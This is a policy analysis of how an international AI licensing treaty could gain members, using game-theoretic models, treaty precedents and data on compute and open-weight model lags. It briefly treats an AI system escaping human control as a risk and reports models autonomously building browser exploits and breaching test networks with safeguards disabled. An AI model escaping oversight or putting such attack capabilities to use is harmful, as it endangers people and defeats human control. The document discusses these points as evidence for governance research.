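| India | A vast number of users and engineers | Guidelines, with no AI statute | Decisions by a body that the leading powers control |
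| Gulf states | Money, energy and large data centres | Few rules on developers | Inspection of data centres |

France has both sponsored and criticised AI rules. In late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in arguing that the AI Act should leave general-purpose models to codes of conduct, partly to protect young companies such as Mistral. In November 2026 it hosted the Paris Call. Its government would probably accept licences that applied only to models larger than Mistral's.

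South Korea's law seems closer to a treaty than Japan's, but its depth is modest. It applies safety duties to models above 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold, and the largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000). The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Both countries rely on the United States for their defence, so they would find it hard to join a treaty it opposed and almost as hard to refuse one it supported.

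India is the most likely of the five to refuse on principle. It has always rejected the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it gives privileges to five nuclear-weapon states. The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would invite the same objection, since it gives Washington and Beijing vetoes over everyone's training runs. India would find a treaty with equal rules for all much easier to accept, though it might still want a late deadline because its government has so far chosen guidelines over law.

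The Gulf states have the least freedom to decide whether to join. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building some of the largest data centres outside the United States and China, but mostly with American chips that they cannot import without Washington's approval. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed one company in each country to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. If the United States joined a treaty, it could make membership another condition. If it stayed out, the Gulf states would have a commercial reason to do the same, because they could attract developers who wanted to avoid licences elsewhere.

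That judgement would change if a Gulf government could get large supplies of Chinese chips, since it could then refuse American conditions. South Korea would move closer to joining if it started fining large developers, as would India if it passed a licensing statute.

### Three forecasts

Observers disagree about what these governments will do, and some expect both leading powers to refuse any formal deal. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press before the Washington summit that a formal agreement "may be near impossible". Sacks thought it would be enough for the two presidents to acknowledge that AI threatens both countries, which would give their officials room to work. The summit's results fit Sacks's forecast well.

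Others think common dangers could lead the two to a deal. After the Beijing summit in May, a Fudan University paper (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. Amodei argued in his essay that slowing development worldwide would require China's cooperation. The Atlantic Council, an American research institute, took a middle position in *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose full title also warns against counting them out.

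The models of free riding do not explain why a bilateral deal is hard. If either power left, the other would probably stop too, so neither could stay outside and enjoy the other's restraint. The problem is closer to the one in the tariff model, where each side fears that the other will cheat. Let *s* be what a state gains if both keep the treaty, *L* what it loses if it complies while the other secretly cheats, and *p* the chance that the other does so. Joining is better than having no treaty if

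(1 − *p*) × *s* ≥ *p* × *L*

or, put differently, if *p* is no larger than *s*/(*s* + *L*). Suppose that *L* is four times *s*. A government should then join only if it thinks the chance of cheating is at most 20 per cent. If new evidence of danger doubled *s*, it could accept a chance of one in three. These numbers are only an illustration, and the formula leaves out the state's own temptation to cheat.

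Fear of AI would therefore help, but the two governments would still need to trust each other. A president who believes that the leading country wins everything will put a very high value on *L*. Inspections would reduce *p*, but both governments would probably find them the hardest part of a treaty to accept. A deal would be more likely if the two could check each other without entering each other's data centres, for example by satellite and customs records, or if they began with duties so light that cheating gained little.

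The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. It would be modest progress if the two sides agreed on a definition of an AI incident. If either side then used the channel to report an accident in one of its own laboratories, that would be much stronger evidence that a deeper agreement was possible. If Washington refused to discuss chips at all, or China suspended the dialogue in response to new export controls, that would favour the first forecast.

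Third, middle powers could go first, as Canada and its partners did with landmines. Europe has much of the necessary law, Britain has the testing expertise, and several of these states control supplies that frontier developers need. They could write common criteria and start licensing releases in their own markets, which would affect American and Chinese companies that wanted to sell there.

So far, though, the middle powers have not acted as a group. Only six countries signed the Paris Call, and Britain is trying to include both the United States and China from the start. A middle power that licensed AI without the great powers would gain less than one that gave up its landmines without them, since the most capable models would still come from countries outside the treaty. It might also face American pressure. Trump, speaking of attempts to control AI, told the APEC leaders that "we won't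 allow that to happen."

The most likely outcome over the next two years is that both leading powers refuse to join a treaty with foreign inspections. A narrow bilateral agreement on testing and incidents is plausible in the same period because it would demand far less. The middle powers would be more likely to lead if the G20 talks failed in 2027 and the EU then offered to accept British and Japanese tests as meeting EU law.

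## What it costs when a major AI state stays out

If the United States or China refuses a demanding licensing treaty, as both probably would for now, the remaining governments must either go ahead without that country or weaken the terms until it accepts them. The better choice depends on how the harm from different developers combines. A strict treaty among some states can do a lot of good if each developer adds its own share of the harm, but it may do none if one careless developer can cause the whole disaster.

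### Two treaties compared

In a hypothetical world, state A has 50 per cent of frontier AI development, B has 30 per cent and C has 20 per cent. Without a treaty, each percentage point of development causes one unit of expected harm, so the total is 100. A strict treaty would cut the harm from its members' development by 80 per cent, but only B and C would join. A mild treaty would cut it by 30 per cent, and all three would join.

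Suppose first that total harm is the sum of the harm all developers cause. The strict treaty doesn't affect A's 50 units but cuts B and C's combined 50 units to 10, so total harm falls to 60. The mild treaty reduces it to 70. The strict treaty is better, even though A, the largest state, stays out.

Relocation can remove this advantage. If a quarter of the development in B and C moves to A to escape the licences, A has 62.5 units. The 37.5 units left in B and C fall to 7.5 under the treaty. Total harm is then 70, the same as under the mild treaty, which gives developers nowhere to go. More generally, the strict treaty removes a share of total harm equal to

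*s* × *c* × (1 − *r*)

where *s* is the members' share of development, *c* is the cut in harm per unit, and *r* is the share of members' development that moves away. With no relocation and an 80 per cent cut, members need more than 37.5 per cent of world development to beat the mild treaty.

Now suppose that the least careful developer sets the risk for everybody, because one uncontrollable system anywhere would be enough to cause a catastrophe. A's developers are as careless as before, so the strict treaty doesn't reduce the risk. The mild treaty still cuts it by 30 per cent. The strict treaty would fail even if A and B joined and only C stayed out, so A's size makes no difference here.

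The mild treaty can fail too, because some safeguards may be useless unless they are strict enough. Security rules that keep out ordinary criminals won't stop a foreign intelligence agency from stealing a model. The table shows how much each treaty reduces harm in these cases.

| How harm adds up | Strict treaty (B and C) | Mild treaty (all three) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all development | 40% | 30% |
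| Sum, with a quarter of development in B and C moving to A | 30% | 30% |
| Least careful developer sets the risk | 0% | 30% |
| Sum, but mild safeguards don't work | 40% | 0% |
| Least careful developer sets the risk, and mild safeguards don't work | 0% | 0% |

In the last case, only a strict treaty that included all three states would help.

### Three types of public good

Safety from a global disaster is a public good: everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped provide it. Economists used to assume that the amount of a public good was the sum of what each person contributed, as in Barrett's model of pollution. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. Everyone gets the smallest amount that anybody provides of a weakest-link good, and the largest amount that anybody provides of a best-shot good.

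Safety is a weakest-link problem when it depends on the least careful developer, but some safety research is closer to a best-shot good. If a laboratory in B discovered and published a reliable way to control advanced models, developers in A could use it too. A's absence from the treaty would then do little harm, provided that its developers chose to adopt the method.

Hirshleifer showed that people fall less far short of the ideal amount of a weakest-link good than of an ordinary good, where contributions are summed, and further short of a best-shot good. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, ran experiments that strongly confirmed this prediction. The shortfall is smaller for weakest-link goods because nobody can enjoy one without contributing to it. Suppose that full safeguards are worth 10 to each of three states,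 A, B and C, cost each state 4, and work only if all three adopt them. Once B and C have adopted them, A gains 6 by joining and nothing by staying out. A's absence therefore does the most damage in the case where A has the least to gain from free riding.

Unfortunately, A may want more than a free ride. If being the only state without restrictions were worth 8 to A, it would stay out. B and C would then each be giving up 4 for safeguards that did nothing, so they would have good reason to abandon them too. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) offers some hope for "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest effort matters most but the others still count. It shows that states can design arrangements that all have reason to keep and that leave them better off than acting separately. However, its analysis starts from identical countries, and AI states differ from one another.

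AI risk could easily depend partly on the least careful developer and partly on the sum of all development. Let *λ* be the share that depends on the least careful developer. The strict treaty then cuts risk by 40 × (1 − *λ*) per cent, while the mild treaty still cuts it by 30 per cent, so the strict treaty is better only if *λ* is less than a quarter. That threshold would fall to a sixth if a tenth of the development in B and C also moved to A. A fairly small share of weakest-link risk is therefore enough to favour the mild treaty, as long as mild safeguards work.

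### How easily developers could move

According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), OpenAI has said that "regulatory arbitrage", moving to escape rules, will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. The paper disputes the assumption behind such warnings, that safety rules slow developers down too much. OpenAI would benefit from lighter rules, so its warning is weak evidence of what it would do.

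The location of computing power is more informative. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. If AI development is split in the same proportions, the invented strict treaty would remove at most 22 per cent of summed harm without the United States, less than the mild treaty's 30 per cent. Without China, it could remove 72 per cent. These estimates are rough, because many AI chips never train a frontier model and foreign companies can rent chips over the internet.

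A developer can relocate without moving any chips by building its next data centre in another country. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, whose results Bogaart and colleagues summarise, found that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, and if nobody retired old chips, around 60 per cent of the world's capacity would always be less than a year old. A country's current share could therefore shrink quickly if developers started building elsewhere.

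Delays would probably drive data centres away more than fees would. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of data centres in different countries. Opening a 100-megawatt American data centre one year late would cost its owner more than $500 million over the centre's life, more than if electricity prices doubled. A one-year delay would also drop the United States from first to fifth in the paper's ranking of countries, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

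These figures are for delays in opening a data centre. Waiting for a training licence would cost less than that, because a finished data centre could do other work in the meantime. Still, a regulator that took six weeks to decide would give developers much less reason to leave than one that took a year.

Chips also cross borders despite governments' efforts to stop them. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The gap does not prove smuggling, though other evidence also suggests it. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and colleagues, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China, enough to fill about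 fifteen data centres of the size in the financial model.

Even leaky export controls make it harder to move AI development to a country that is short of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that must take part. It also suggests that the United States might manage for a time with domestic rules alone, if export controls preserved its lead and very strong security kept its models from being stolen. Chinese models are only months behind, so the first condition does not hold today.

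Staff are harder to move than computing work, since people have families and need visas, but they may not have to move. A team in London can run a training job in Texas or Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Anthropic have hired researchers in London and Zurich as well as California. A treaty that licensed only training on members' territory would not cover training that teams there run remotely in non-member states.

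Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, distinguish between where a company is headquartered and where it operates. Companies based in Switzerland hold nine recorded positions in the AI supply chain, but carry out only one of those activities there. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam hosts four. If treaty members required licenses both for training on their territory and for training abroad by their own companies, a developer would have to move both its headquarters and its computing to avoid licensing. Liu and Turobov caution that hosting either a company's headquarters or its operations does not by itself give a government control.

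Nobody has measured how much frontier development would move out of countries that joined a strict treaty, so the example's figure of a quarter may be too high or too low. Relocating to the United States would be easiest, because it already has most of the chips. Production also shifted towards countries without emission limits under Kyoto, even though factories are usually harder to replace than rented computing power.

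### How far open-weight models trail the leaders

Open-weight models released in a state outside the treaty can reach member states even if no developer relocates. How much this matters depends mainly on how capable those models are compared with the ones the treaty would license.

Raschka calculated the three-month lag for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, by finding the first publicly available closed model to reach its score on a combined index. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open model. Among earlier releases, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch and DeepSeek-R1 was 130.

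Other estimates of the lag in general ability are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months.

The gap is wider for some skills. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model for cyberattacks, GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, found a lag of four to seven months for two slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

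Public tests may also overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions or on similar ones. Open models are even further behind the leading laboratories' best systems, because those laboratories have stronger models they have not released.

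A lag of several months gives members some protection. UK AISI describes it as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. With a six-month lag, the treaty helps if repairs take four months, but mostly postpones the harm if they take two years, as they might in a hospital with old equipment.

Some serious AI abilities have already spread. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM-5.3 studied Firefox security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. It then built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome.

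Closed models have since advanced. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their cyber safeguards switched off, both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. If open models stay six or seven months behind, people could download one with this ability in 2027. But the institute has warned that past lags do not show whether open models will match the latest jumps.

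Safeguards on open models offer limited protection. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models. Stronger safeguards would help only up to a point, because anyone with the weights can often train the safeguards away.

The lag also limits how long members can take to license a model. If regulators took three months to approve each release, an unlicensed model of similar ability could be available at about the same time. The outsider might slow down too if it had been learning from the members' public models, but some users would still not wait for a licensed release. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that severe restrictions without a regulated alternative are likely to push demand towards providers outside Western rules.

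Even if every major state joined the treaty, this problem would remain unless the licences covered open releases. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the leading closed models on Raschka's measure. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework does not yet cover open models.

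### Which risks cross borders

Scholefield and colleagues report the argument that harm from AI crosses borders. This is truer of some harms than others. The entries in the table are inferences from how each harm could happen.

| Harm | Where it falls | How it adds up | Cost of a missing AI state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice or unfair decisions from an AI product | Mostly where people use the product | Separately in each country | Low, if members regulate what companies sell |
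| Cyberattacks | Anywhere with an internet connection | Partly summed, partly weakest-link | High if its models are open or poorly guarded |
| An engineered pandemic | Potentially everywhere | Mostly weakest-link | Very high |
| An AI system that escapes human control | Potentially everywhere | Disputed | Very high if one system is enough |

The damage from cyberattacks depends on both the number of attackers and the weakest safeguards available, since each attacker can choose which model to use. One lenient state could supply criminals in every country. Strict rules elsewhere still have some value, because good defences reduce the damage.

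An engineered pandemic is closer to the pure weakest-link case, since one success could harm the whole world. But an attacker would need materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as a model. Governments can control some of these separately, so restricting models is not their only defence.

People disagree most about loss of control. If a single system could kill everyone, as Scher and colleagues believe, every absent AI state is critical. If control slipped away gradually through mistakes by many systems, the harm would be closer to the sum of those mistakes, so a partial treaty would be worth more.

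For the gravest risks, then, the weakest-link share is probably well above one quarter, the point at which the mild treaty becomes better in the example. But this favours a mild treaty only if mild safeguards work, and there is good reason to doubt that they do, because safety tests are still immature. A treaty that required developers to run tests they chose themselves could include every AI state and still fail to stop a dangerous system.

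### What a partial treaty can still do

Supporters of a strict treaty can reply that it would protect its members' users whatever the absent state did. The EU's AI Act already covers foreign models offered in Europe. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) notes that some observers see the Act's provisions as an attempt to stop developers from avoiding the law by relocating. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a tax on data centres encourages companies to train and run their models elsewhere, whereas a tax on the use of AI is harder to escape because customers stay where they are.

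Suppose that, in the invented example, 20 of A's 50 units of harm come from products that its developers sell in B and C. If those products had to meet the strict standard, harm would fall by another 16 units. The treaty would then remove 56 per cent of total harm instead of 40, and developers would gain less by moving to A.

Market rules in B and C work only while A's developers want to sell there. Those developers could withdraw their products, or use their most powerful models only inside their own companies. The rules also do little against an attack launched from A, or against a model that people can download for free.

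A partial treaty would also give regulators practice. They would learn how long an assessment takes, which tests developers can game and what evidence is worth asking for. If an accident later persuaded A to join, the members could offer it criteria they had already used.

Regulators can even learn about an outsider's models without a treaty. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined a Chinese model that came out on 16 July, with its weights due for release later that month. The two institutes found it significantly weaker at cyberattacks than the latest frontier models, but they had no power to delay the release. Regulators also learn less from such tests than they would from training records, so those in B and C might still know too little about A's strongest systems.

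Governments can use both treaties. If B and C kept the strict standard and A accepted the mild one, summed harm in the example would fall by 55 per cent, more than under either treaty alone. Even if a quarter of the development in B and C moved to A, the reduction would be about 49 per cent. But if the risk depended only on the least careful developer, the reduction would be only the 30 per cent that A had accepted.

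## Ways to gain members without lowering the requirements

Negotiators can make joining a treaty more attractive without lowering its requirements. They can wait until more states are willing, reward members or penalise outsiders. They can also promise that the treaty will bind nobody until a rival joins, postpone the hardest duties, or make withdrawal easier.

### Admitting states in stages

Many international organisations begin with far fewer members than their designers eventually want. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that starting small can be a rational strategy. The keenest states form the organisation and set a demanding standard, and others join later, when they are ready to accept it.

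The strategy depends on how members vote and whom they admit. In the earlier example of eleven states polluting the same water, the five keenest states set a limit of three units. Suppose they then admit the others one at a time, starting with state 6. Under simple majority voting, the limit holds when state 6 joins, because only three of the six members want a looser one. Once state 7 joins, four of the seven do, and they can vote to loosen it. If loosening requires two thirds of the votes, the founders can admit three states without risking the limit, but not a fourth. If it requires three quarters, all eleven can join and the limit still holds.

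However, no voting rule makes a strict limit attractive to a state outside the treaty. To join, State 11 would have to cut its pollution from eleven units to three. Under staged admission, the treaty therefore grows only if states' preferences converge, perhaps because clean technology gets cheaper or because outsiders see that the early members have done well.

*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* tested the argument on European trade from 1958 to 1992 and on twenty environmental agreements, and found support in both. The European Community grew from six members to twelve in those years while removing more of the trade barriers between them. But trade was also growing elsewhere, and twenty agreements are too few to rule out other explanations. For example, a small group of neighbours may reach a deep agreement because their problem is easy, regardless of their admission policy.

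A more recent model, in *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation*, gives less support for starting with a deep treaty. In this model, members cooperate only partly, and a small group can grow large. The resulting agreements are broad, shallow and short-lived, but no country does worse under them than under narrow, deep and long-lived agreements, and some do better. The model concerns problems like climate change, where every country's effort adds to a common stock, so it applies less to dangers that one careless developer could cause.

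A voting rule that makes the standard hard to loosen would usually make it hard to tighten too. To keep pace with better algorithms, the founders could write automatic tightening into the treaty, for example by cutting the computation threshold by two thirds each year unless three quarters of the members voted to stop.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom doubted that admitting states in stages suits security agreements. One likely reason is that a trade bloc can leave a reluctant state outside for years at little risk, while the state outside a security agreement may be the one its members fear most. A strict licensing treaty that did not plan to admit the United States or China until its second decade would leave most frontier development unlicensed during its first.

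Countries' preferences on AI could also diverge. A country without a frontier developer can easily accept strict criteria, but would find this harder once one of its own companies approached the frontier. It may be better to admit such countries early, while they have no companies to license, than to wait until they seem ready.

### Benefits for members and penalties for outsiders

A club benefit is an advantage that parties can share with each other and withhold from outsiders. Safety from a global disaster cannot be one, because it is a public good. If a treaty adds a club benefit, free riders miss out on that benefit by not joining.

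Barrett's ten-country example shows how large the benefit must be. A club benefit worth 600 to each member would bring in a fourth country, but holding all ten would take one worth 12,600 to each. More generally, a treaty with *k* members needs a benefit of at least

200 × (*k* − 1) × (*k* − 3)

for any *k* above three. The figure rises quickly because each member does more as the treaty grows, which makes leaving more tempting.

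The Montreal Protocol of 1987 included a club benefit. From 1990, it barred parties from importing controlled chemicals from non-parties. It later also banned exports of the chemicals to non-parties and imports from them of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Non-parties that showed they met the protocol's limits were exempt, so the bans targeted states that avoided the duties. The bans also discouraged manufacturers from moving to countries outside the treaty.

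After the Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989, another 151 states joined. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* cites research that credits the protocol's trade bans for several of these states' decisions to join, and a 2003 study that disputes this. The effect of the bans is hard to separate from the effect of the money that rich countries offered. Governments agreed in 1990 to create a fund for developing countries, and China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

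In a simpler case, members of the Atlantic tuna commission restricted imports of tuna caught by ships registered in certain non-member countries. Joining would give the shipowners access to those markets, so they pressed their governments to join. Belize, Honduras, Panama, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Sierra Leone reformed their fishing rules and joined.

*Using Trade Provisions* examined 647 environmental treaties concluded between 1945 and 2015, comparing the number of trade provisions in each with how many states joined and how many amendments members adopted after it took effect. Controlling for treaty length and age, each extra provision restricting trade was associated with about 15 per cent more new members and 23 per cent more amendments. Provisions that made trade freer had no clear effect on either. In a sample of the amendments, most strengthened environmental protection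 or the bodies responsible for it, so these treaties seem to have gained both breadth and depth over time.

This evidence for penalising outsiders is weaker than it first appears. Only 23 of the treaties regulated imports from non-parties, and 32 regulated exports to them. Most of the restrictions applied to members as well, and the measure also includes limits on extracting natural resources, which nearly all the treaties contain. The measure's link with new members weakens by more than half when the analysis accounts for the number of founders. Treaties with the United States as a founding signatory gained almost five times as many later members as those without it, which is discouraging for a treaty that the United States might refuse.

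**A climate club.** Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calculated how large a penalty on non-members a climate agreement would need. Members of the proposed club would price carbon emissions at or above an agreed minimum and put the same tariff on every import from non-members. Nordhaus finds that stable groups are as small as Barrett's without a penalty, but that with a fairly low tariff most countries would join a club with a carbon price of up to $50 a tonne.

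In a version with a carbon price of $25, the United States would emit about 800 million tonnes more each year if it stayed out of the club, causing about $16 billion of damage to other countries. If every other country were a member, a 2 per cent tariff would cost the United States about $10 billion a year. The net cost of cutting those emissions would be a little over $8 billion, by a rough calculation from these figures, so the United States would do better to join. Doubling the carbon price would roughly quadruple that cost. A deeper club therefore needs a heavier penalty, as Barrett's example also implies.

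Nordhaus chose a tariff on all goods because one based on carbon content would affect too little trade. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity, so such a tariff would hardly affect its coal-fired power stations. A general tariff is also a more credible threat than ending cooperation, because members gain from imposing it, whereas ending the treaty would hurt them too.

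That believability depends on outsiders not retaliating. Nordhaus proposes amending trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but that would also require an international agreement. Nobody has tried a climate club of this kind. Iverson (2024) models a variant in which a second tier of countries avoids tariffs by setting a carbon price at a fixed fraction of the first tier's. With the United States and the EU as the first tier, the arrangement achieves only a third of the efficient cut in emissions.

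**Market access for AI.** Trager and colleagues would enforce their certification scheme through trade. In one version, a state could keep its certificate only if its own laws penalised uncertified states. A state that refused to enforce the rules would lose its own access to members' markets, which would discourage governments from leaving enforcement to others, as they usually prefer to do.

Aviation and shipping already use milder versions of this penalty. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if the country's safety oversight falls short of international standards. Ports can detain or turn away ships from countries that fail shipping standards. Each country controls its own airports and ports, so it can impose these penalties without a vote by an international body.

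Governments would find AI harder to stop at the border than a plane, because a car part designed with an unlicensed model may look exactly like one designed without it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol faced a similar problem with goods made using the banned chemicals but no longer containing them, and in 1993 they decided that banning such goods was not feasible. Market penalties would work better on AI services that foreign companies sell directly, since regulators can identify the seller and the model.

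**Access to chips.** Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, under which members would not export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to states that failed international safety checks. It is modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries without international safeguards. Access to chips is a strong incentive to join because a few countries control their production, and companies that rely on stockpiles soon fall behind competitors that can buy newer chips.

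The agreement would start with a register of who owns each advanced chip, based on reports from as few as six companies. Members would later add a documented chain of ownership and random audits, then security features on the chips. They would withhold chips from non-participants only in the last phase. Belfield estimates that the most advanced AI chips make up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips, so the controls need not affect most of the electronics trade.

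How well the threat works depends on the state. It would be strong against the Gulf states, which need imported chips for their data centres. Export controls already keep the best American chips from China, so the agreement would have to work as a reward, with controls relaxed after China had passed the checks. The threat would be weakest against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could in theory withhold essential machines and parts from it, but they rely on American military protection or support.

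Critics object that exclusion encourages the excluded state to build its own supply chain. A government that expects to make competitive chips in five years will weigh only five years of lost supply when deciding whether to join, and the prospect of exclusion gives it a reason to spend more to shorten the wait. It may then sell chips to other outsiders, which would weaken the penalty for them too. Belfield accepted this risk in 2024 but judged that self-sufficiency was years or even decades away, and argued that existing export controls already created the same incentive.

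Treasury Secretary Bessent's view that Chinese chips remain many years behind supports Belfield on timing. But if the controls have already persuaded China to build its own industry, an offer to relax them will be worth less each year. Chips are therefore a better incentive for a treaty that governments could agree on soon than for one they might reach in the 2030s. A believable path back to full supply would also encourage rivals less than a permanent ban would.

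A treaty can also attract countries by offering members money and technical help. In the study of 647 treaties, those with a fund gained about two and a half times as many later members as those without one. Trager and colleagues suggest that an international body could monitor companies on behalf of governments that lack the staff. Nordhaus warns, however, that bargaining over payments can make an agreement unstable. If three countries share 300 units equally, two of them can vote to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. Whatever the new division, two countries can again vote to give themselves more.

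### Waiting for the states that matter

A government may want a strict treaty but fear being the only serious competitor to accept one. An entry-into-force threshold can remove that fear, because a government that ratifies early has no duties under the treaty until enough other states, or particular states, have ratified too.

In theory, a threshold can also reduce free riding. In Barrett's ten-country example, a country benefits from staying out because the other nine carry on without it. If the treaty took effect only with all ten, a country that stayed out would get 3,800 instead of 20,000.

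The weakness is that the other nine would not want to keep their word, because each would get 16,600 from a treaty of nine but 3,800 if they gave up. A reluctant country could therefore expect them to drop the threshold and go ahead. Even if it did join, the threshold would not make it stay. Under general treaty law, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to start, although negotiators can write a different rule into the treaty.

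A treaty's threshold for taking effect can name particular states or require a share of the regulated activity. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states, and took effect in 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature. The Montreal Protocol needed at least eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for two thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals, and took effect about fifteen months after its adoption.

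The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows the risk of making a treaty's entry into force depend on particular states. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states that had nuclear reactors in the 1990s have all ratified it, so any one of them can hold up the others. More than 170 states have ratified it since 1996, but it is still not in force because several of the 44, including the United States, China and India, have not. India objected to the clause from the start because it made the treaty depend on India's consent.

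An AI licensing treaty could come into force only once its parties held a set share of the world's AI computing power. If the United States has 72 per cent and China 10 per cent, as one estimate suggests, the United States could block the treaty at any threshold above 28 per cent, but China only at a threshold above 90 per cent. At 80 per cent, the treaty could come into force for the United States while China stayed out, which American senators would almost certainly reject. Naming both countries as required parties would assure each that it would not be bound without the other, but would let either of them block the treaty.

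Countries' shares of computing power also change much faster than their shares of emissions. Kyoto used emissions from 1990 and Montreal used consumption from 1986, and both remained reasonable guides for some years. Computing capacity more than doubles each year, so a table of national shares could be out of date before most parliaments had voted on the treaty. If the treaty used current shares instead, a state could gain a veto by building data centres.

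Finke notes a similar danger in conditions for relaxing a treaty. If the limits on AI could end only after a named state joined a global development project, that state could prolong the limits by refusing to join.

Latin American governments reduced the veto problem in the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which they opened for signature in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of the region. The treaty was to take full effect only after every eligible state had joined and several outside powers had made related promises, but each state that ratified could waive those conditions for itself. Most did, so the treaty was in force among them by 1969. Brazil ratified without a waiver because it did not want to be bound before Argentina, its rival. Argentina ratified in 1994, and Brazil waived the remaining conditions that year.

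A licensing treaty could copy this rule. The EU, Britain and Japan could waive the threshold and start licensing, while the United States and China could each ratify on condition that the other did too. Neither would have to go first or be able to stop the rest. The drawback is that important countries can stay outside for a long time, as the two Latin American countries with the most advanced nuclear programmes did for a quarter of a century.

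### A framework treaty with later protocols

A framework treaty sets general aims and leaves detailed duties to later protocols, which its members need not accept. This postpones the hard choice, in the hope that governments will accept more once they have worked together and learned more about the problem.

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas see two main advantages to a common framework for AI. It could keep the United States and its allies in the same negotiations as China and a group of developing countries, when the two groups might otherwise create separate rules. It would also avoid fixing detailed rules before anyone knows what advanced systems will be able to do or which safeguards will work. Governments rarely manage to amend a treaty with many members, so an early mistake could last for decades.

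The main disadvantage is delay. Villalobos and Maas compare the dates on which several frameworks and later agreements took effect.

| Framework treaty | Later agreement | Time between taking effect |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |
| Convention on Biological Diversity | Cartagena Protocol on modified organisms | 10 years |
| UNFCCC | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
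| Convention on Biological Diversity | Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources | 21 years |
| UNFCCC | Paris Agreement | 22 years |

Ten years would be far too long for AI, and even the Paris Agreement's five-year cycle would be too slow. Governments moved faster under the ozone treaties, but conditions were unusually favorable. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, a few companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, and some of those companies expected to profit from substitutes. Frontier AI also has few producers, but a developer that has to delay a model has no obvious substitute to sell.

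Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that governments often choose a framework treaty because they cannot agree on anything stronger, and that the disagreement may remain when they start negotiating the protocols. They propose a hybrid treaty, with detailed duties where states already agree and general ones elsewhere. It would list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines, and basic compliance checks would begin at once.

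The Basel Convention of 1989 on hazardous waste took this approach. It set detailed rules for shipping waste but left governments to decide in a later protocol who pays for damage. Governments adopted that protocol in 1999, but it was still not in force 25 years later. A deadline can make governments negotiate, and perhaps adopt a text, but it can't make parliaments ratify it. The first treaty should therefore include whatever the founders most need. For AI, that might be a duty to license the release of the most capable models, with training licences and foreign inspections left to protocols.

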